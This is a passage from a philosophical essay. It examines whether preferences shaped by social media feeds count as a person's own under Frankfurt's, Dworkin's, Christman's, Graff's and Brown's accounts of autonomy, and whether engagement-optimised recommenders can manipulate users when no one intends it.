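Philosophers disagree about whether a woman's preferences are her own when they have come to match her feed. On a structural account, they are her own if she is content with them, because only their fit with her present attitudes matters. On a historical account, how she came to have them also matters. On other accounts, the answer depends on whether she has good reasons for them, or on how well she understands herself.

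### Frankfurt: does she want to want it?

The best-known structural account goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers later adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Its central idea is the second-order volition, a person's desire that a particular desire move her to act. On this account, a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly wants to act on it.

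Besides the unwilling addict, who wants to stop wanting his drug, Frankfurt describes two others with the same craving. The willing addict is happy with his craving. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that he would do whatever he could to get it back if he found himself abstaining. The third, the wanton, has no view about which of his desires should win. Many people probably scroll as wantons on an ordinary evening. The desire to scroll doesn't overpower them, but they haven't made it their own either.

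Ines opens the app meaning to watch for ten minutes, and she endorses watching for that long. After that, she resembles the unwilling addict. On Frankfurt's account, the desire that keeps her there until midnight is not her own. The verdict would be the same if she had loved late-night comedy since childhood and the feed had merely supplied it.

Ruth and Daniel both pass this test because they approve of what they now want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that on strict theories of this kind, it doesn't matter where people's higher-order attitudes came from or whether they are rational and well informed. Daniel's concern about immigration would therefore be his own even if every post that led to it were false.

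Frankfurt's account runs into trouble when the feed produces the endorsement as well as the desire. Suppose Ines begins to see videos in which cheerful people explain that late-night scrolling is self-care and that the guilt is the real problem. After a few months she agrees. She still scrolls past midnight and is just as tired the next day, but she no longer minds. By Frankfurt's account she has become more autonomous, since she now wants to have the desire that moves her. Asking whether she endorses her new attitude doesn't help, because the videos may have influenced that judgment too, as well as any higher-order judgment about it.

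Frankfurt's defenders can fairly reply that some guilt is misplaced, and that a friend who talked Ines out of hers might have done her a favor. Her values had to come from somewhere, and these are the ones she has now. But this reply applies equally well however she came to change her mind, so a structural account gives no way to distinguish a good argument from a hundred repetitions of a slogan if both leave her equally content.

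### Dworkin: could she judge it for herself?

Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, tried to close this gap. He agreed that an autonomous person identifies with her motives, but added that the process of identification must meet conditions he called procedural independence. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his requirement that no influence make this process "in some way alien to the individual".

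For feeds, the condition separates influence on what someone wants from influence on how she judges what she wants. Ruth's feed gave her something to like, which she then judged for herself over a year of Sundays, working with clay and with a teacher to talk to. Daniel could weigh any arguments he got from the accounts he followed. But if those accounts also convinced him that every newspaper and statistics office lies about immigration, they damaged his means of checking those arguments. The contented Ines is less autonomous than she seems if repetition wore down her judgment, but not if the videos persuaded her with an argument she could have rejected.

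Dworkin's condition needs a principle for deciding which influences make reflection alien. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory is incomplete if it merely stipulates that some influences pervert a person's reasoning, because it doesn't explain why those influences do so and others don't. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that Dworkin later stopped requiring people to identify with their desires and instead required, among other things, the capacity to ask whether they do. Ines asks herself that most nights, so she has this capacity, and something else would have to explain what is wrong with her viewing.

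In *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) apply procedural independence to digital platforms. They use the term more broadly, to mean that a person is competent and her beliefs and desires are authentic. They argue that some platforms undermine authenticity through a kind of conditioning. A notification draws the user in, she acts because she expects a reward, the reward varies unpredictably, and she then invests something in the app, which brings her back. Ines may keep swiping for a similar reason, since a very funny video could turn up after any number of dull ones.

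Their examples also show how hard it is to judge a process apart from its results. The language app Duolingo sends lapsed users a picture of its mascot in tears, hands out badges unpredictably and lets skill scores decay. Rubel and colleagues find this largely unobjectionable, because users value learning a language. They object when Uber uses uncertain bonuses and status tiers to keep drivers working to the point of exhaustion. The techniques are much the same, so these verdicts must depend partly on the value of the result. If that is right, we could not settle whether Ruth's interest in pottery is her own just by inspecting how her feed kept her watching. We would also have to consider what pottery does for her.

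### Christman: would she reject it if she knew?

John Christman leaves this judgment to the person concerned. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he holds that a person's trait is not autonomous if she would feel deeply alienated from it when she reflected on how it developed. Alienation means experiencing the trait as an outside force, wanting to be rid of it and resisting its effects. He imagines a committed revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, her devotion to it was not autonomous.

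Christman's test concerns a person's attitude to the trait rather than to its history. He gives the example of someone who thinks his upbringing was too strict but accepts the character it gave him. Ruth could likewise learn that a company had tracked how long she looked at each video in order to sell advertising, find this distasteful, and still go back to her wheel. Her interest would pass the test. Ines's late-night desire fails even before she learns how it was formed, because she already wants to be rid of it.

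Daniel can't answer without information. He would have to find out at least four things:

- whether he would care as much about immigration if he had never seen these accounts
- why the feed suggested them, for example because similar users followed them or because their posts provoked replies
- what the feed passed over, such as corrections or equally relevant posts on the other side
- which of the claims he relies on are false

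Nobody can tell him the first with any confidence, since experiments measure only average effects. Even the platform would find the second difficult, because, as Brown explains, a recommender builds its own categories from patterns in the data, and engineers rarely know what those categories are. Existing explanations give little detail. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature might show a user that she has looked at pages about haircare, but Graff notes that it doesn't explain why the ad appeared when it did. The last two are easier to provide. A platform could show Daniel the posts he saw alongside similar ones that it ranked lower, and he could look up the facts. Finding out that he saw twenty alarming reports and none of the corrections would probably trouble him more than any fact about the software.

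His reaction may also depend on how someone describes the history to him. "A program showed you more of what you were already reading" and "a company tested what would keep you agitated" could both be true of the same feed. Christman himself reviews evidence that people resist information that challenges their self-image and often mistake the causes of their own behavior. If Daniel has spent a year arguing about immigration with his brother-in-law, he may accept almost any story about how he came to his views.

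Christman replies that his test does not require accurate self-knowledge. He calls it "purely subjective" because it depends on how things would look from the person's own point of view. That suits his aim of explaining why citizens should be able to speak for their own values in politics. It makes the test less suited to detecting a feed's influence, since two people with the same feed and the same new opinions could get opposite verdicts if one felt deceived and the other did not mind.

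If Daniel learns the whole story and simply doesn't mind, his shrug counts as acceptance. Christman requires only that a person not be alienated, which allows for mixed feelings and doesn't require wholehearted approval. But the shrug proves little if Daniel says in advance that he doesn't care to know, because the test is how he would feel if he reflected. Christman says that someone who never reflects is not autonomous with respect to a trait she would reject if she did. A shrug can also express resignation. Someone who says "they all manipulate us anyway" may dislike what has happened to him but see no point in fighting it, which is closer to alienation than to acceptance.

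Christman also excludes reflection that takes place under distorting influences, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves little chance to raise questions. An ordinary feed seldom has that much power over an adult who also has colleagues, relatives and books. A subtler problem is that Daniel would already be concerned about immigration when he judged how that concern developed. An earlier version of the test, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (2020), partly avoids this because it depends on whether the person resisted the desire as it developed, or would have resisted had she noticed it developing. Daniel cared most about schools and taxes at the time and might well have resisted. But Ruth might also have resisted if she had noticed that a hobby she knew nothing about was starting to take over her Sundays. The earlier version protects people from being won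 over without noticing, but it can also count a new taste as non-autonomous just because they would once have resisted it.

### Graff: reasons and commitments

Graff doubts that anyone can show that a platform intends to manipulate its users, so he looks directly at the damage to their autonomy. On his account, an autonomous person must be able, often enough, to act for reasons that really are good, and her decisions must, often enough, fit with her commitments, projects and plans.

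The first condition depends on a distinction between normative reasons, which count in favor of doing something, and motivating reasons, which are the ones a person acts on. If a dentist can cure your toothache, that is a normative reason to visit her. If you go because of it, it is also your motivating reason. If you go believing she can help but she can't, you still have a motivating reason, but you are mistaken in thinking it a good one. Autonomy requires being able to make your motivating reasons match your normative ones.

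Graff adds coherence because there are usually good reasons for more than one course of action. Alice, who bought concert tickets one evening when she felt dissatisfied, could reasonably go out or stay in. If she has decided to spend her evenings learning French, that decision gives her new reasons. She may still have good reasons to go out, but they no longer fit her plan.

A feed could undermine either condition by weakening a person's abilities or by making them hard to use.

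| | Acting for good reasons | Keeping to commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakening the ability** | Making it harder to tell truth from falsehood or to deliberate | Lowering the self-esteem a person needs to stand by her plans |
| **Making the ability hard to use** | Presenting falsehoods as if they were reasons | Offering a tempting reason just when a passing mood makes it seem strong |

Graff thinks these harms are likely because ranking models are trained to get reactions, whether or not people have good reasons for them. The models can also detect Alice's moods from detailed data, and they will exploit or cause a mood whenever doing so raises their score. Moderators can remove some false posts, but they can't know that Alice is easily swayed when she feels left out. It would help only partly if the app told her it had noticed an interest in livelier evenings. She could consider whether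 she really had one, but the concert might still draw her away from her French.

By this standard, Daniel's new concern is partly his own. A falsehood can't count in favor of anything, so he has good reasons only where the claims he relies on are true. The encyclopedia's entry suggests why this should matter to his autonomy as well as to the quality of his vote. Suppose Daniel wants to support whatever will make his town safer, but a false post leads him to back a policy that will make it less safe. In a sense he never authorized himself to back that policy, because what he authorized was the pursuit of safety.

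Ines fails mainly on coherence. Each video may be worth two minutes of her time, and each decision to watch one more may look reasonable alone, but together these decisions defeat her plan to read or sleep. Ruth also used to do something else with her Sundays, but she knowingly gave it up. Graff allows commitments to change with experience and asks only that a person either follow through on a decision or knowingly revoke it, and Ines has done neither.

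Unlike Frankfurt's account, Graff's requires a view about what people have reason to do. Graff does not choose between philosophers who tie reasons to what someone would want after rational deliberation and those who think some things are worth doing regardless. Both groups can therefore accept the account, but it does not settle hard cases. If the contented Ines still preferred five hours of comedy to sleep after careful thought, the first group would say she had good reason to watch, and some of the second would not.

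The account also needs evidence that feeds do these things often, and Graff leaves a fuller review of that evidence to future work. He acknowledges that findings on self-esteem are inconclusive. The experiments on political feeds measured people's opinions but not their reasons for holding them. The evidence on coherence is better, because many people kept to screen-time limits they had set themselves.

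### Brown: a feed as a mirror

Brown divides authenticity, or being oneself, into volitional alignment and self-understanding. Volitional alignment is Frankfurt's harmony between what a person wants and what she wants to want (her second-order desires). Self-understanding means knowing what her second-order desires are, or knowing enough about herself to form good ones. Someone can do well on one and badly on the other.

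On alignment, Brown objects that feeds frustrate second-order desires by design because they learn from clicks and viewing time. This objection fits Ines's case. But a feed can also help people understand themselves. Brown's main example is Hao, the man in San Francisco's Castro neighborhood whose feed shows him a lot of gay and bisexual content. He is bisexual but has been with his wife since his early twenties, and his attraction to men has become a minor part of his life. He takes the posts as a sign that he behaves like other LGBTQ+ people, and begins to want to explore his bisexuality.

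The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to relying on such statistical inferences about one's own mind, because it is up to each person to decide what to believe and want. Brown answers that Hao does not defer to the algorithm but uses what it shows him to raise questions that only he can answer, as he might use a friend's remark. People learn a good deal about themselves from others, and a browsing history may contain things they would never tell a friend.

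Hao may have misread his feed, however, since it may only reflect where he lives. A mistake like this matters more for Farah, another of Brown's invented characters, who comes from a conservative Muslim family and considers herself progressive. When her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women, she concludes that she behaves like one, and responds by seeing less of her relatives. If the posts appeared only because she lives in Whitechapel, a London neighborhood with many Muslim residents, she is trying to suppress a trait she doesn't have.

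In both cases, the person's belief about why the posts appeared does as much to form the new preference as the posts do. Christman's question distinguishes the two cases. Hao was bisexual all along, so he could learn why the posts appeared and still want to explore his bisexuality, while Farah might be appalled to learn why she saw hers. Frankfurt's question would not distinguish the cases, as long as Farah stands by her decision.

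*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) describes a slower version of the same process. A system sorts people into broad categories and keeps showing them matching items, until someone starts to see herself as a fan of a genre or a member of a group that had never mattered much to her. The paper adds that people are often poor judges of their own tastes, so a recommender's picture of them may sometimes be more accurate. Daniel's feed may have revealed that he worried about immigration more than he admitted, or he may have concluded that he must care about it because he kept seeing it.

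### Where the verdicts diverge

The theories agree about Ruth and Ines as first described. They disagree about Daniel, and about Ines once she has stopped minding.

| Theory | Ruth | Daniel | Ines | Ines, once her feed has led her not to mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Her own | His own | Not her own | Her own |
| Dworkin (1981) | Her own | Depends on whether the feed impaired his judgment | Not her own | Depends on whether the feed impaired her judgment |
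| Christman | Her own | Depends on how he would react to the history | Not her own | Depends on how she would react to the history |
| Graff | Her own | Partly, as far as his reasons are good | Not her own | Depends on her reasons and on whether she knowingly changed her plans |
| Brown | Authentic | Aligned, but he may misunderstand himself | Not aligned | Aligned, but she may misunderstand herself |

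Frankfurt and Graff agree about Ines but disagree about what would help her. On Frankfurt's account, ending the conflict is enough, whether she stops watching or stops objecting. On Graff's, she would also need a good reason for giving up the reading and the sleep.

### The reply that all tastes have unchosen origins

A woman who grew up in a potter's family did not choose her interest in pottery either. Her parents gave her clay before she was old enough to judge whether she liked it, whereas Ruth came across pottery as an adult and could have scrolled past it. Bonicalzi and colleagues consider whether recommendations might just be the online equivalent of word of mouth.

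None of the theories in the table counts against a preference merely because it has an outside cause, so the reply doesn't refute them. Incompatibilists come closest to doing so, since they hold that people don't govern themselves if causes beyond their control fully determine their motives. If they are right, feeds, parents and brainwashers all threaten autonomy equally, which gives us no reason to worry about feeds in particular.

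The reply is more troubling as a challenge to say which causes matter. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that theories appealing to a person's causal history may struggle to separate influences that defeat autonomy from ordinary ones without being arbitrary. Frankfurt avoids the problem by not making this distinction. On his account, a person's upbringing doesn't make her less autonomous, but neither does any method of getting her to endorse a preference, however crude.

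Dworkin can say that an influence undermines procedural independence when it impairs judgment, but many families would fail that test. A child whose parents punish questions has less procedural independence than Daniel, who can close the app and ask someone else. That seems the right result, but it means that the test separates some feeds and families from others, not feeds from families. Christman can distinguish Daniel's feed from his upbringing only if Daniel reacts differently to the two. Daniel might disown an opinion on learning that it came from an algorithm but keep one that he got from his mother on equally poor evidence. Christman's test would then treat the two opinions differently, even if Daniel's reaction reflected only a dislike of algorithms.

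Brown and Graff offer more general differences between friends and feeds. Brown points out that friends can explain their recommendations. In his example, he tells his partner to take a job because she would make a great manager, which gives her a reason to assess and perhaps a new ambition. Feed users mostly have to guess why something was recommended. But friends often influence us without explaining anything, through what they wear or laugh at, and few people think less of the tastes they picked up that way. For Graff, a considerate friend acts on our moods only for reasons he thinks important, whereas a ranking model does so whenever it increases engagement. Graff's distinction is the most promising way to tell a feed from a friend, but it depends on how often feeds actually do this and how they compare with real friends, since some friends also spread rumors and sulk when contradicted.

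Even then, the difference may lie in the platform's conduct rather than in the preference. Graff imagines that Alice, already feeling left out after looking at party photos, gets a message from her friend Brandon inviting her to the concert. Her decision may be just as poor as if she had clicked on the advertisement. But Brandon doesn't know her mood, and he won't send a similar message every time she feels that way. The platform can predict that its system will prompt many users when they feel as Alice does, so it can be at fault even when a particular choice is no less autonomous than one a friend prompted.

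## Can a feed manipulate people if nobody intends it to?

Alice's decision to buy concert tickets may be equally poor whether the platform's advertisement or Brandon's message prompted it, yet many people would say that only the platform manipulated her. That judgment is puzzling if nobody at the platform had Alice in mind, or even knew that the software had learned to show people party photos before concert advertisements.

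### Why the commercial motive seems to matter

Part of the suspicion that feeds manipulate people comes from how platforms make money. Graff explains that platforms train their ranking models on time spent, engagement and ad clicks because these correlate with profit. Nobody has to wish users harm, but to the extent that a company tunes its feed to revenue, what is good for users counts only where it brings in more money.

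Suppose the company behind Ines's video app tests a bedtime reminder. People who get it watch less at night, which cuts advertising revenue by 4%, but fewer of them delete the app. The company adopts the reminder if keeping those users brings in an extra 5% and drops it if that brings in only 3%, even though Ines would get the same extra sleep in both cases.

Most trade runs on self-interest, and people rarely object. Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, recall Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The butcher wants money, the customer wants meat, and either can refuse the deal. But Nys and Engelen point out that this defense is weaker when customers don't have fixed preferences and a clever design can change what they want. If a feed helped create a desire, the fact that it now satisfies that desire is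 weak evidence that the platform and the user wanted the same thing all along.

### Accounts that require an intention

Philosophers have often defined manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do, and a self-interested motive is not enough. In 1996 Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the manipulator's own ideals for them, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. On this definition, a salesman who frightens a customer about a trivial danger is manipulating her if he knows it is trivial, but not if he sincerely shares her fear.

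Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice, a tendency to steer other people too much, in the wrong ways or towards the wrong ends. Her example of the opposite vice, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), is failing to stop someone from driving home drunk. Baron thinks manipulation requires an intention, though it may be subconscious. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses.

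Without some such requirement, far too much would count as manipulation. Contagious yawning bypasses reason entirely, but as Nys and Engelen point out, someone who yawns isn't manipulating the people who yawn back. Brandon is innocent for the same reason, since he didn't know that Alice felt left out and so could not have meant to take advantage of it.

### Looking for the intention behind a feed

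Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds a model to suggest videos and advertisements that people will find interesting, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the model does something the engineer did not foresee: it shows users videos calling for insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathize and others are horrified but can't look away, and both groups watch and click.

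If this is manipulation, someone or something must have the intention that Noggle, Baron, and Susser and colleagues require. Graff considers three candidates and finds problems with each.

The company that runs a feed is the obvious candidate for having an intention to manipulate its users. But most philosophers who have analyzed group intentions reduce them to the intentions of individuals. We could instead attribute to the company whatever intention best explains its conduct, but companies control their public statements carefully, so the evidence for any particular intention is poor.

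Employees could intend the manipulation, but a large organization can also produce a result that none of them foresaw, even if the company as a whole could have foreseen it. One team chooses the training target, another supplies the data and a third approves the launch, and each can truthfully say it didn't mean to exploit anyone's insecurity.

Whether software itself can have intentions is so controversial that Graff thinks critics of platforms shouldn't rest their case on it. It is much easier to show that a system has an incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes incentive from intent and says that a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. The simulated recommenders that learned to polarize their users had an incentive in this sense, although nobody had programmed them to change anyone's opinions.

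### Can a company's aims supply it?

Nys and Engelen think we should look for intentions in the companies that use feeds as tools, rather than in the feeds themselves. A billboard advertisement can be manipulative because of the advertiser's intentions, even though the billboard has none. Similarly, laws are coercive because the state uses them to coerce. Companies spend heavily on designing their platforms to make money, and Nys and Engelen hold that this purpose counts as sufficient intention.

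Part of their evidence is Google's advice to app developers to consider several ways of making money from an app. Graff objects that this shows only that Google wants revenue, not what kinds of influence it means to use. A 2017 remark by Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, is better evidence because it describes a method as well as a goal. He said the company had set out to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible by exploiting a weakness in human psychology. But Parker was one former executive talking about the company's early years, and his remark doesn't show what today's engineers intend.

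Nys and Engelen also have a reply that doesn't depend on quotations. They adopt Baron's view that a person can manipulate others through recklessness, if he aims to get them to do what he wants and doesn't care enough about whether his methods respect them. On this view, a company can manipulate people without intending to weaken their judgment, if it wants them to keep watching and is indifferent to how the feed achieves this. Executives would find it hard to deny the aim, since they train their models to increase viewing time, among other things. Indifference is easier to show than a plan to exploit people. If a company learned from its own tests that a design worked mainly on tired users, and kept it for that reason, that decision would be better evidence of the company's attitude than its press releases.

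But the butcher also wants customers to buy and may care nothing for their autonomy. So a company's aim and indifference alone can't make it manipulative. Nys and Engelen add that manipulation works sneakily and by non-rational means, so their account depends on how the feed affects people as well as what the company wants.

### Influence that persists because it works

In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues drop the requirement that manipulation be intended. They start from the idea that manipulation influences people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making. To exclude accidents, they add that an action by a person or machine is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people this way helps explain why the action happens.

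An example from Cardiff University illustrates the condition. A man who is three months sober sees a stranger in a restaurant who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The resemblance influences him in a way that bypasses his reason, but this effect does not explain why the stranger looks that way. The imaginary Instagram model, by contrast, shows the insurrection videos partly because such videos keep people watching more than they would have rationally chosen to.

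A ranking model can meet the condition without anyone noticing. Suppose it is choosing whether to show Alice an ad for a concert or a French course. She has a 4% chance of clicking on the course ad in any mood. Her chance of clicking on the concert ad is normally 2%, but it rises to 6% when photos of her friends at parties have put her in a low mood. If the model picks the ad she is more likely to click, it will show her the concert ad after the photos. If the photos had no effect on her, it would have shown her the course ad. The concert ad's greater effect on her in a low mood therefore helps explain why she sees it.

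Now suppose her normal chance of clicking on the concert is 5%. The photos still raise it to 6%, and she may decide badly, but the model would have picked the concert even at 5%. This resembles Brandon's message, which he would have sent whatever her mood. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering relies on a similar comparison, with a system that cannot change anyone's preferences.

The condition doesn't make every engagement-ranked item manipulative. Ruth's feed showed her a pottery video because people like her tend to watch such videos to the end. If they watch because they find pottery interesting, the video holds their attention without bypassing their judgment. To tell her case from the gun advertisements, we need to know how each item gets its reaction, and the engagement record doesn't show that.

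Now suppose that over the years Brandon has drifted, without noticing, into messaging Alice on evenings when she usually agrees to come out. These happen to be the evenings when she feels left out. His timing meets Pepp and colleagues' condition, because its effect on Alice helps explain why he messages her then. It seems harsh to call him a manipulator, but if someone pointed out the pattern, he would have a good reason to change it. The condition therefore seems better at identifying influence that somebody ought to correct than at identifying people who deserve blame.

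Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, also drops the requirement of intention and puts function in its place. A recommender can have the function of keeping people engaged even if nobody meant it to affect them as it does. Klenk counts purposeful influence as manipulative when the aim of showing people their reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. He compares this to a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because sound arguments happen to win elections.

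By this standard, YouTube's "watch next" recommendations are manipulative, and the video that introduced Ruth to pottery seems to have been manipulative too. An engagement score doesn't depend on whether she has a reason to watch. Klenk's view captures what feels cold about such a system, but it applies equally to the feed's best and worst recommendations. He acknowledges a similar danger of calling too many generative AI systems manipulative.

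### Graff's comparison with negligence

Graff thinks Pepp and colleagues are on the right track but doubts their condition is usable. The models behind feeds are so complex that often no one can explain why they produced a particular result. A platform could find a partial explanation by experiment, for example by checking whether concert advertisements still follow party photos once the model can't detect users' moods. This would reveal a general pattern, but not why Alice saw that advertisement that evening.

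Graff proposes to ask about risk instead. On his view, influence is wrong if it predictably risks undermining people's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. When a building collapses on its tenants because the housing company neglected it, the company is at fault whatever it intended. A platform is likewise at fault if it knew, or should have known, that its feed put users' autonomy at risk and did nothing. Graff doesn't mind whether anyone calls this manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests that, for AI systems in general, the law could look to foreseeable harm when intention is hard to establish, as it does in negligence.

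This suits the way companies make decisions. Carroll and colleagues observe that anyone who chooses a recommender also implicitly chooses to produce certain states of mind in its users. An executive may not know what those states will be, but she can find out a good deal by testing, and refusing to test would not excuse her. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said that it had never used this information to target advertisements. That denial matters a great deal on an intention-based account, but on Graff's account the company would also have to show that its models could not learn to exploit such moods by themselves.

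The comparison with housing is weakest on what counts as reasonable care. Engineers broadly agree on how strong a wall should be, but there is no agreed measure of how much autonomy a feed may put at risk. A platform also can't refrain from influencing people, since any order of posts will influence them somehow. Even the chronological feed in the 2020 Facebook experiment had a drawback, since it carried more content from untrustworthy sources. So Graff's condition that the influencer could refrain has to mean that a less risky ranking was available, and someone has to show that it was.

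### Would people have chosen any better without the feed?

Nys and Engelen object to all attempts to locate the wrong of manipulation in the influence itself. They argue that such attempts assume people would otherwise have decided rationally, which is often false. People choose a beer because it is at eye level, and they choose a marriage partner on a hunch. If a non-rational influence were enough to discredit a decision, we would have no grounds for respecting most ordinary decisions. Nys and Engelen call this the Raising the Bar Problem. They conclude that manipulation differs from other influences in who is behind it and what that person wants.

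Graff replies that autonomy is a matter of degree, so what matters is whether a feed leaves people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. Suppose Ines would lose 20 minutes of sleep to television on a night without her app, but loses 90 minutes on a night with the app. Her self-control is imperfect even without the app, but the app still makes her lose another 70 minutes of sleep.

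The encyclopedia's entry offers another answer, using the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. This example doesn't settle the case against feeds, because the man acts on purpose. A closer comparison is a railway company whose automatic doors have learned to close when certain passengers are off balance, because this keeps the trains on time. The company would have to fix the doors even though nobody had programmed them to do that, and even though passengers sometimes fall over anyway.

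Graff's comparison with asbestos also requires evidence that exposure to a feed raises the risk across a population. That evidence is stronger for habits than for political opinions, so a platform could more easily foresee keeping Ines awake than damaging Daniel's judgment about immigration.

### Does motive affect the preference or only the blame?

Suppose a public library runs a feed to encourage people to take up crafts, and it shows Ruth the same videos in the same order as the commercial feed did. She would end up with the same wheel, the same evening class and the same reasons for liking pottery. On Frankfurt's, Dworkin's and Graff's accounts, her interest would be autonomous in both cases or in neither, because none of these accounts depends on what the feed's owner wanted. The owner's motive could make a difference only on Christman's account, and only through Ruth's reaction to it.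 If she felt deeply alienated from her hobby on learning that a company had cultivated it for profit, that would count against the preference.

Motive is useful evidence when we don't know how a preference arose. If Ruth began to lose sleep over pottery videos, the library would have a reason to show her fewer, while the company would have one only if her tiredness threatened its revenue. Over millions of users, we should therefore expect a commercial feed to form more preferences by exploiting people's weaknesses than the library's would. That is a reason to examine such preferences more closely, but not to doubt one that has already passed the examination. Similarly, if we learn that a witness was paid, we have a reason to check her story but not to reject the parts that other evidence confirms.

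Nys and Engelen argue that a company can wrong people without undermining their autonomy. They describe a woman who loves running and values her health, and a company that uses this knowledge to sell her its shoes. She remains autonomous, but the company cares about her goals only as a means to a sale, and they find that indifference objectionable in itself. On Graff's view, the company does nothing wrong, because it puts nothing at risk. Graff's view seems better in this case, since the same complaint would apply to any shopkeeper who sells people what they need without caring about them. Indifference is more serious when the company has the power to change what its customers want.

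A good motive doesn't excuse every method either. The encyclopedia's entry describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision supports her autonomy overall and may be right to do so, but an honest way would have been better. If the library's feed had drawn Ruth to pottery by making her ashamed of her idle Sundays, the library would have done something wrong, but her love of pottery could still be her own.

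## Do scale, opacity and limited awareness make feed influence different?

If motive doesn't make a feed-formed preference less a person's own, some other feature of feeds might. Critics often point to how many people feeds reach, how hard it is to see why they choose particular posts, and how little users know about either. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) distinguishes the threat that hidden technological influence can pose to a person's autonomy from the damage it can do to collective values such as democracy, which depend on citizens who decide independently. A feature of feeds may matter a great deal for one of these harms and hardly at all for the other.

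### Reaching millions of people

"Scale" can refer to how many people a feed reaches, how often it reaches each of them, or how closely it fits each one. The number of people doesn't directly affect whether any one person's preference is autonomous. Daniel's concern about immigration would be no less his own if a hundred million others saw the same posts.

The number can decide an election, though. Suppose that 10 million people vote, and that without the feed one party would win by 5.04 million votes to 4.96 million. Half of the voters use a feed that causes only 1% of them, or 50,000 people, to switch from that party to the other. The first party then loses by 4.99 million votes to 5.01 million.

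The 50,000 need not have lost much autonomy either. If the feed moved every user's opinion by one point on a 100-point scale, the people whose votes changed would mostly be those who were almost undecided between the parties. They would still have nearly all the reasons they had before, and a chat with a neighbor could have changed their votes too.

Neighbors often influence votes, but they push in different directions. If 10,000 editors in towns of equal size each moved local opinion by one point, in a direction decided by coin toss, their effects would nearly cancel out, and national opinion would typically shift by about 0.01 points. A single ranking formula that moved everyone one point the same way would shift national opinion a hundred times as much, even though its effect on each reader would be no larger than an editor's. X's ranked feed in 2023 seems to have pushed users in one direction,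 towards conservative positions.

This is a question of power over a society. Brown observes that because attention is limited, controlling what users see is a new social power. In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel and colleagues describe freedom as "undominated self-government". Philosophers usually define domination as being subject to someone else's unchecked power, whether or not that person uses it. By that standard, a company that could tilt an election by changing a few weights would be a problem even if it never did so. That problem would call for a check on the company, but it would not be a reason to discount Daniel's vote.

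Simulations in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) suggest that ranking has a large effect on what users pay attention to. Changing the algorithm made users' attention more diverse, and the gain was about ten times as large as any change from behavioral measures, such as prompting people to think about accuracy before they shared a post. The comparison is biased toward the algorithm because the researchers changed the ranking of all the leading accounts but applied the behavioral measures only to posts from untrustworthy ones.

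### Repetition and fit

How often a feed reaches someone can affect her autonomy. Suppose Daniel sees five posts about immigration a day for a year, and these 1,825 posts cover only 40 incidents. He has then seen each incident about 45 times. Someone who read one full report of each incident would have the same reasons for concern. If the repetition makes the problem seem larger to Daniel, something besides reasons has influenced him, and on Graff's account that makes his concern less autonomous. Repetition can also be harmless, as when Ruth's hundredth pottery video finally shows her how to center the clay. It isn't unique to feeds either, since parents repeat things to their children for years.

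Feeds' fit to each individual is more distinctive. Susser starts from *Nudge*, the 2008 book in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein point out that people in a cafeteria tend to choose the food at eye level. He asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for every person who walked in. Websites and apps routinely do this, using what they have recorded about each person's interests and vulnerabilities. Customers in an ordinary cafeteria can notice together that the cakes are always in front and complain. They are unlikely to discover the pattern in Susser's cafeteria, where a man with a weakness for cake sees cake and the woman behind him sees salad.

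Evidence is mixed on whether fit makes political persuasion stronger. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI and did not find that messages tailored to the individual were much more effective than a single generic message. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites other research in which psychologically tailored messages did better than generic ones. But feeds also use fit to hold people's attention, not just to persuade them. Personalization led Spotify users to stream more podcasts, and Alice's concert advertisement depended more on its timing than on any argument. So fit may threaten Ines's control over her evenings more than it threatens Daniel's judgment about immigration.

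### Why engineers can't always explain a recommendation

A feed is opaque partly because its code is secret, and a company can end that secrecy by publishing the code. X did so in January 2026. According to the accompanying documents, as quoted by PPC Land, engineers had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Hand-engineered features are signals that a person chose, such as whether a post contains a video. In their place, X uses a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict a user's reactions from her history of likes, replies and shares.

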